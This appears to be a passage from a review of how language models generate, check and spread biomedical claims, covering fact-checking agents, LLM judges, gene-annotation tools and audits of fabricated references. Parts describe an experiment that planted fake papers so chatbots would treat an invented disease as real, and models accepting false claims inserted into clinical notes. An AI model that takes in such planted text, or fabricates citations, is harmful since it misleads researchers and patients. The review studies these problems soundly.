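The agent in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* learned to search by trial and error. Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, check SciFact claims repeatedly, and trained it to favour the attempts that earned a higher reward:

reward = verdict + 0.5 × search + evidence − fabrication

The verdict term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The search term is the share of queries that use AND or OR. The evidence term is higher when the cited abstracts appear to support the conclusion assigned to them. It also rises with each additional abstract, but by less each time, so one perfect abstract scores 0.63 and three score 0.95. The fabrication term is the share of citations with an identifier that the search did not return or a quotation that doesn't closely match the abstract.

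Training raised the agent's accuracy on SciFact from 80% to 90% and lowered its rate of fabricated evidence by almost 20 percentage points. On HealthFC, which the agent had not trained on, accuracy rose from 70% to 77%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 scored 81% on SciFact and 72% on HealthFC with the same search tool but without the training.

A simpler reward, given only for correct verdicts, produced 89% on SciFact and 72% on HealthFC. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 191 and 327 claims, so the additional reward terms led to two more correct verdicts on SciFact and 17 more on HealthFC. The additional terms therefore helped mainly on less familiar claims, although the comparison covers only one base model.

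Wang and colleagues left out the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, so the 90% is not comparable with the 62% in Saglain's experiment. Without those claims, Saglain's searching models would have scored 78% and 73%, close to the untrained agent's 80%. Leaving them out also limits what the result means for unsupported claims about genes.

### Finding papers that disagree

A checker that searches only for supporting papers will tend to confirm whatever a model has written. The BioGen track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme run by the US standards institute NIST, therefore asked teams to find contradicting papers as well. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes this as a shift from the 2024 track, which focused on whether systems could cite evidence for their answers.

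In 2025, teams received 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions and searched nearly 27 million PubMed abstracts. For each sentence, they could submit up to three new supporting papers and up to three contradicting ones. If they found both kinds, they had to list the contradicting papers first.

The systems were much better at finding papers that support a claim than papers that contradict it. Gupta and colleagues report that the InfoLab team's best runs had F1 scores of 67 out of 100 for supporting papers and 16 for contradicting papers. None of the seven runs from another team, SIB, scored above 5 for contradicting papers, and three scored zero.

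The organisers' baseline program submitted the top three search results as supporting papers without checking what they concluded, and 51% of those papers counted as correct. This result may make finding support look easier than it is. The method works for well-established statements because researchers publish many papers that agree with them. It would work poorly for a disputed link between a gene and a disease, because a paper that refutes the link can rank as high in a search as one that proposes it.

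The low scores for contradictions could also be due to a lack of contradicting papers for some sentences, such as one describing cannabidiol as a chemical found in cannabis. A language model also supplied the labels treated as correct in calculating these scores. Experts separately assessed 244 abstracts, but for only 10 of the questions.

### Checking gene claims against databases

A program can check many statements about what a gene does against curated databases instead of papers. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *GeneAgent*, which does this for the task Hu and colleagues had given to GPT-4, naming the function that a set of genes shares. GPT-4 first writes a name and an explanation. GeneAgent splits these into claims, looks up the genes in 18 databases, labels each claim "supported", "partially supported" or "refuted", and revises the text.

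Across 1,106 gene sets, GeneAgent generated 15,903 claims and checked all but 0.4% of them. It labelled 84% of the checked claims supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted, and gave no clear decision on the other 7%. At least one claim lacked full support in 794 of the gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its text for 703 of these.

People reviewed GeneAgent's decisions on 132 claims and found 92% correct. But they judged whether each decision followed from the database evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, so a decision could count as correct even if GeneAgent had used the wrong database. In their own error analysis, Wang and colleagues found that GeneAgent had rejected a correct name because the databases were incomplete, and accepted a wrong one after using an unsuitable database.

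The final names were only slightly closer to the accepted ones. Average similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.689 to 0.705 for the 1,000 sets from the Gene Ontology and from 0.708 to 0.761 for 50 sets of cancer proteins.

A separate test seems to show a larger benefit, but GPT-4 may have received some of the expected answers. When GPT-4 listed functions for 56 gene sets, 56% of its terms matched the answer key without any gene descriptions, and 81% matched when it had GeneAgent's reports. The answer key came from g:Profiler, a tool that GeneAgent also uses. Wang and colleagues describe blocking g:Profiler only for gene sets from the Gene Ontology, and these gene sets came from elsewhere.

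Another approach is to look up the facts before the model answers. In *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, Joy and Su (2026) gave models links from 61 biomedical data sources, then asked which gene mattered most in how a drug treats a disease. With the links, accuracy rose from 51% to 76% for GPT-4o mini and from 70% to 79% for GPT-4o. The smaller model gained more, probably because it had learned fewer of the answers in training.

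### Can models grade evidence as ClinGen's curators do?

ClinGen's experts decide what a paper reports and how much weight to give its evidence. *CGBench* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tested eight models on this kind of judgement, using decisions ClinGen had already published. The models received the full text of each paper and the relevant ClinGen instructions, so they did not need to search.

One task used the codes that curators assign to evidence about a DNA variant. The code BS3, for example, applies when well-established laboratory studies show that a variant does not damage the protein. The instructions for a code can differ between diseases. In each of 242 test cases, the model had to decide whether a paper met the requirements of a given code.

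Most of the models were too lenient. GPT-4o, which had the highest F1 score (0.634), accepted 80% of the evidence that curators had accepted, but also 56% of the evidence they had rejected. Curators had accepted 43.4% of the cases, so a program that always answered "met" would have an F1 score of 0.605. GPT-4o's accuracy works out at about 60%, compared with 57% for always answering "not met".

This matters for claims about disputed genes, because their literature contains many papers with suggestive but insufficient evidence. A lenient model could accept each paper's evidence as sufficient and conclude that the link between gene and disease is well supported.

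In another task, closer to ClinGen's grading of links between genes and diseases, four models extracted the experimental evidence from papers, assigned it to categories and scored it. Curators had recorded an average of 1.3 pieces of evidence per paper, while the models found between 2.3 and 3.4. Only about half of GPT-4o's categories matched the curators', and the other models were less precise. A checker that added up points for all this evidence would grade some links too highly, although ClinGen's caps would limit the effect.

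The models also had to decide whether a piece of evidence deserved a score above, below or equal to the default. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, matched the curators 44.5% of the time. The study's random baseline scored 15.8%, so o4-mini had some skill, although Queen and colleagues call its result roughly random.

None of the tasks involved assigning a final grade such as "Definitive" or "Disputed", which requires weighing a whole body of literature. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. The results are therefore a reason to test current models on this task before relying on them, not a measure of what current models can do.

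### Can one model judge another?

Most of these trials use one language model to score another, because experts can't read tens of thousands of pairs. This is easier to justify when the scoring model is given the source text, because it can then check whether a passage supports a statement without having to recall the right answer.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge against three doctors on 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority verdict removes some individual mistakes. GPT-4 also agreed with the individual doctors about 85% of the time on average, which is a fairer basis for concluding that it did as well as another doctor.

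A judge might favour text from its own model family. Wu and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-4 judge 100 pairs from Claude, an Anthropic model. Its agreement with the doctors was 89%, almost the same as for GPT-4's own statements. Saglain avoided the problem by using a Qwen model to judge citations from Gemini. In a check with known answers, that judge accepted 21 of 25 relevant abstracts and none of the 25 mismatched ones.

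The risk is greater when the judge also sets the reward during training. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B both to train their search agent and to score its evidence afterwards, so the agent could have improved by learning to find abstracts that this particular judge scored highly. The improvement remained when GPT-4o scored the evidence instead, from 64.7% to 69.9%, which makes that explanation less likely.

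Models that judge claims are less reliable in specialised genetics. Queen and colleagues used a model to decide whether an explanation for a code matched the ClinGen curator's. Measured against manual review, the best version of this judge had an F1 score of 0.744. Giving it the paper lowered the score to 0.723.

GPT-4o's explanation matched the curators' in 49% of the cases where it had chosen the right code, according to this judge. The figure rose to 70% when the prompt included 30 examples of curators' decisions. Queen and colleagues suggest that the examples may have taught GPT-4o to imitate the curators' style, which would make the judge more likely to find a match. So part of the increase may not reflect better reasoning.

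The ranking of two systems can depend on whether they are scored against human labels or by a model judge. On SciFact's human labels, SciClaims scored 0.68 and an older program called MultiVerS scored 0.73. When a Qwen model judged both programs on newly extracted claims, it rated 66% of SciClaims' labels correct, compared with 62% for MultiVerS. MultiVerS was trained on SciFact, which may explain the reversal. But Ortega and Gómez-Pérez report no human check of the judge, so it's hard to know which ranking to trust for new claims.

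### What human reviewers add

Models can be very accurate when they only have to extract what a paper reports. *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction* (Yin, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 406 full papers about genes linked to congenital heart disease and compared the results with CHDgene, a database compiled by people from the literature. Average accuracy ranged from 87.7% for GPT-4o to 97.6% for Grok 4.

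These averages cover four fields: the gene's symbol, its full name, the disease and the type of heart defect. A database entry is fully correct only if all four are right. If errors were independent and equally common across fields, about 91% of Grok 4's entries would be fully correct, but only 59% of GPT-4o's. A curator would still have to check every entry to find the wrong ones.

The test also left out harder cases, such as papers that examine a gene thoroughly and find no link, or that report a link that later studies overturned. All 406 papers were already known to describe a gene linked to heart disease. The models correctly rejected another 406 papers, but these contained no genetics or mentioned genes only as background.

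Yin and colleagues recommend using a model to propose each entry and having a human curator verify it and fill any gaps. They also suggest comparing several models and sending disagreements to a person. Agreement is more informative here than in closed-book tests, because each model is given the paper. But comparing models wouldn't reveal a tendency they share, such as the leniency in CGBench, so curators would also need to check some entries on which all the models agree.

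Human curators also make mistakes, so a reviewer has to check the paper when a model and a database disagree. In a few cases, a model listed a plausible heart defect that CHDgene's curators may have overlooked, and the scoring counted it as an error.

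## What happens when unchecked claims enter later analysis

If a curator misses a wrong entry, it stays in the database for later users. They usually see only a gene, a disease and a stated link between them, with no indication that a language model wrote the original sentence or that nobody checked it.

Generated sentences can become data in at least five ways. For three of them, the case for harm is still an argument:

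| What the sentence becomes | What researchers have shown | Evidence of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A link in a knowledge graph | Models can propose missing links | Argued |
| A label for a set of genes | Some explanations contain unsupported sentences | Argued |
| A ranked drug or drug target | Ranking systems use models to propose candidates | Argued |
| Training text or a search result for another model | Chatbots repeated an invented disease from fake papers | Spread shown in an experiment |
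| A sentence in a review | Published papers, including reviews, cite works that don't exist | Fabricated references observed, harm to patients not measured |

### From a sentence to a ranked drug

Knowledge graphs have gaps, and a language model can fill them with little effort. *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?* (2025) describes a test in which models listed treatments for a disease, along with standard drug codes that a program could store directly. The test compared these lists with a reference graph of 105,290 known links between drugs and diseases. On one measure, a list succeeds if it contains at least one drug from the reference. A list with one such drug and nine unsupported ones would therefore succeed, but adding the whole list to a graph would introduce nine unsupported links.

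Other programs then learn from the graph. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) describes DrugKLM, a system that looks for new uses for existing drugs. One part uses a language model to break a disease down into mechanisms, such as genes with abnormal activity, and propose drugs that might act on them. Another part learns from the links in a graph how close each drug is to each disease, and ranks the drugs by that closeness.

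The program learns from examples of both correct and wrong links. It generates the wrong ones itself and discards any that the graph already contains. It would therefore treat an unsupported link in the graph as correct and never use it as a wrong example. If that link joined a gene to an unrelated disease, a drug that acts on the gene might rise in the ranking for that disease. If a laboratory then tested the drug and it failed, nobody could trace the failure to the unsupported link unless the graph recorded where each link came from.

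A label for a set of genes is more likely to mislead a person than a program, because biologists use it to decide what to study next. About one in eight sentences in GPT-4's explanations lacked support. *Streamline automated biomedical discoveries with agentic bioinformatics* warns that wrong descriptions of gene function can mislead experiments and waste resources. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* adds that invented functions may be hard to detect without checking databases and original papers. Both warnings are plausible, but they don't show how often this happens.

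Claims about single genes carry a similar risk. *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* describes asking ChatGPT what mechanism links the gene MGAT5 to rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT answered that "studies have shown" the gene to be more active in patients' joint tissue, described how this might cause inflammation, and listed several references. Because the question presupposed a link, ChatGPT could have given a mechanism even if a statistical program had picked out MGAT5 by chance, and the chance result would then have looked confirmed.

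### What an imperfect filter lets through

Checking claims before they enter a database helps, but how much it helps depends on how many of them were unsupported to begin with. Suppose a filter catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. These numbers are invented, as are the three batches of 1,000 claims below:

| | 100 unsupported | 500 unsupported | 800 unsupported |
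| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims that pass | 20 | 100 | 160 |
| Supported claims that pass | 810 | 450 | 180 |
| All claims that pass | 830 | 550 | 340 |
| Unsupported share of those that pass | 2.4% | 18% | 47% |

The filter is equally good in all three columns. A short formula gives the result for any batch:

odds after = odds before × (share of unsupported claims that pass / share of supported claims that pass)

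The odds are the number of unsupported claims divided by the number of supported ones. This filter multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. In the second batch, the odds fall from 1 to 0.22, so 18% of the claims that pass the filter are unsupported.

Obscure genes are the hardest case because a model has learned little about them, so more of its claims are likely to be unsupported. The filter may also catch a smaller share of these unsupported claims, because more of them are likely to be templated, and templated claims often pass a co-mention test. If the filter caught only half of the unsupported claims in the second batch, 36% of the claims that passed would be unsupported.

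Small error rates also add up when an analysis combines several claims. Suppose a proposed disease mechanism has ten links, all of which passed the original filter, and errors are independent. The chance that at least one link is unsupported is 22% if the links come from the first batch and 87% if they come from the second.

A second filter would reduce the unsupported share in the second batch from 18% to 4.7%, but it would also reject another 45 supported claims. These figures hold only if the two filters make independent mistakes. Two programs that search the same abstracts will tend to accept the same wrong claims, so the second will catch few that the first missed.

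### Doctors as the filter

Human readers can also fail to catch false claims. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes a trial in which 20 emergency and trauma physicians at four German hospitals each read four medical abstracts written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians were willing to act on accurate abstracts in 31 of 40 ratings and on false ones in 23 of 40.

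As a filter, they caught 43% of the false abstracts and rejected 23% of the accurate ones. At those rates, if half the claims in a batch were unsupported, 43% of the claims that passed the filter would still be unsupported, compared with 18% for the hypothetical filter above.

Accurate abstracts persuaded physicians to act 78% of the time and false ones 58%, so Yesil overstates the result in writing that the doctors "fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones". But the trial was so small that the difference could be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.85, which includes 1, the value for no difference. Each physician also gave four ratings, so the 80 ratings are not fully independent.

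A physician might believe an accurate abstract but see no reason to change a treatment, so ratings of accuracy are more direct evidence of belief than willingness to act. Those ratings averaged 3.15 for accurate abstracts and 2.88 for false ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores for structure and grammar were nearly identical. A specialist might do better on a familiar gene, but few people know the literature on an obscure one well enough to notice a mistake without looking it up.

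Two other studies support this. Ashoo (2026) reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and that 13% of the clinicians detected none. In a randomised trial, physicians who received error-prone advice from a model were 76% accurate, compared with 90% for the control group. The participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which did not remove the problem. None of these studies involved gene databases, where curators have more time and normally read the source.

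### Fabricated references in published papers

The best observational evidence concerns references, which are easier to check than gene claims because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles, and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers.

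The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In early 2026, one paper in 277, or about 36 per 10,000, had at least one fabricated reference. Over the whole period, only about one in 24,000 checked references was fabricated.

The rate was 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 per 10,000 for other papers. These figures must count affected papers, because the overall rate was 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000. The higher rate in reviews matters because people who write clinical guidelines rely on them. Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 checked references were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the topic and named real urologists as authors.

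Topaz began the audit after a similar mistake. Lin (2026), in the Chinese-language interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, reports that Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the references, but missed an invented one, which a journal editor questioned.

The audit could not determine what caused the rise. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but paper mills and deliberate misconduct may also have contributed. Practical Neurology notes that the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and that its validation estimated the share of flagged references that were fabricated (91%) but not how many fabrications the audit missed. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the count probably omits many fabrications.

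A second audit suggests the problem is much bigger. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central. Some titles always fail to match, for example because of formatting errors, so they measured how much the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before ChatGPT. In PubMed Central, the excess reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 excess unmatched references per 10,000 papers, more than 25 times the rate Topaz and colleagues found at the end of 2025.

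The true figure probably lies between the two. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because it excludes references that have real titles but invented details. But the estimate is a statistical excess, not a count of proven fabrications, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise it.

Peer review removed few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Corrections after publication are also rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers flagged in the Lancet audit had not been corrected.

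None of this gives an error rate for gene claims. A sentence with a fabricated reference may still be true, and other papers may support it. Some sentences also cite real papers that don't support them. Zhao and colleagues describe this problem as more common and harder to detect than fabricated references, and their audit would miss it completely. If chatbots caused most of the rise, the audits do show that authors have published machine-written material without opening the papers it cites, and so without checking its claims against them.

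The audits did not measure harm to patients either. In Lin's interview, Topaz says the team did not follow patients and makes no claim about how many were harmed. Topaz argues that errors can pass from papers to systematic reviews and then to guidelines, and points to evidence that paper-mill articles have already entered reviews used for guidelines.

### From papers back into models

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Thunström of the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of an invented disease to test whether a false claim in a paper would reach AI models. The disease, "bixonimania", was a skin condition around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, reports that the major chatbots later treated it as real, despite deliberate warning signs in the papers. A chatbot with web access can pick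 up such an error without retraining, by finding the paper in a search.

Models may also be more likely to accept a false claim when it appears in professional-looking text. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* describes a test of 20 models on hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation inserted, and on social media discussions. According to heise online's *Medical False Statements*, the models accepted false claims 46.1% of the time in clinical notes and about 8.9% of the time in Reddit posts. Style may not explain the whole gap, since the notes and posts did not necessarily contain the same false claims. But text from a biomedical model reads like an abstract, so a second model could also be more likely to accept false claims in it.

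Zhao and colleagues argue that future models will learn today's fabrications because developers train them on the same open archives, and Topaz shares this concern. Little-studied genes would again be the most vulnerable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only four abstracts discuss a gene, and all four link it to Leigh syndrome. If later reviews contain six generated sentences that link it to breast cancer, six of the ten disease links for that gene in a model's training text will be to breast cancer. Six sentences would make almost no difference for a gene with 5,000 abstracts. The audits measured references and did not test what later models learned from them.

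Repetition also makes errors harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only in other papers' reference lists. Their matching program accepted a title as genuine if several papers cited it, so it could miss a fabricated title once enough authors had copied it. A database that ranks gene–disease links by the number of supporting papers has the same weakness.

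### Could an unsupported claim be a useful hypothesis?

Every new discovery is an unsupported claim at first, so a filter that removes all unsupported claims would also remove good ideas. Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, argue that some hallucinations are useful for this reason, and tested the argument in a laboratory. They asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that might together harm MCF7, a common breast cancer cell line, but spare a line of non-cancerous breast cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of non-cancer drugs, and the researchers found none of them paired in the cancer literature.

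The researchers scored each drug pair by how much more effect it had than the better drug alone. Five of the 12 pairs had positive scores, and three of those beat the positive controls, which were pairs of established cancer drugs. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of the four new pairs it suggested had positive scores.

This is a success, since a checker who rejected every pair without published support would have rejected all of them, but its size is hard to judge. GPT-4 chose the controls, and they were easy to beat, with one pair of cancer drugs scoring 1.02 and the other −2.59. GPT-4's best pair scored 4.83, but the researchers did not retest it in the second round of experiments. The researchers did not test randomly chosen pairs of non-cancer drugs, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 did better than chance. All the experiments used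 cells in a dish, and many drugs that work there fail in patients.

The explanations that GPT-4 gave for its drug pairs look like templated claims. All 12 include the words "may enhance", and most end with the death of MCF7 cells or damage to their DNA. For cimetidine, a drug for excess stomach acid, GPT-4 wrote that reducing gastric acid may enhance another drug's effect on the cells, but cells in a dish are not exposed to gastric acid. It justified pairing furosemide with mebendazole by saying that furosemide reduces the reabsorption of sodium, which happens in the kidney. That pair still had a slightly positive score, 0.72. A drug pair can therefore pass a laboratory test while the reason given for it remains unsupported, and anyone who added that reason to a database because the experiment worked would be adding an untested claim.

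TruthHypo, Xiong and colleagues' benchmark of newly reported links, is more relevant to gene claims. Without sources, GPT-4o was 55% accurate on gene–disease pairs, compared with 39% for a program that always answered "stimulate". This suggests that a model can anticipate some findings before they are published. With a knowledge graph and older abstracts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 62%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly.

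The TruthHypo benchmark makes the task easier than real discovery, because two-thirds of its gene–disease pairs are linked. Suppose a model proposes a link for 80% of linked pairs and 30% of the others. If two-thirds of 1,000 pairs are linked, 84% of its proposals will be right. If only ten are linked, it will make about 305 proposals, of which eight will be right, and a laboratory would have to test about 38 proposals for each real link. The benchmark's links come from text mining, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory test.

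Hallucinated claims can be useful only if everyone who handles them knows that nobody has tested them. Burger (2026) warns in *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* that hallucinated inferences in molecular biology "could have devastating consequences". In an interview for *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026), however, Burger accepts that a hallucination could lead to a genuine discovery, much as laboratory accidents have. Öz explains that testing a wrong idea in a laboratory may waste time and money, but the experiment can expose the error, whereas generated data used as evidence can help support a false finding.

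A claim can easily lose its qualifications when others reuse it. Xiong and colleagues cite the breast cancer study as an example of drug combinations that laboratory experiments validated, without mentioning that the experiments used only cell lines. A knowledge graph can lose even more detail. "Gene X may contribute to disease Y" becomes a gene, a link and a disease, and the record omits "may" unless the graph's designers include a field for it. The designers could store generated claims under a separate type of link, such as "proposed by a model", along with the model's name, the date and the sources searched. A program that ranks drugs could then exclude those links.

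The label marking a claim as untested has to be part of the stored link, because a note in the original paper would be much less reliable. Labenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that freely available AI literature tools could not reliably detect or flag retracted studies, although a retraction is the most formal warning a journal can give. An informal note is even easier to miss.
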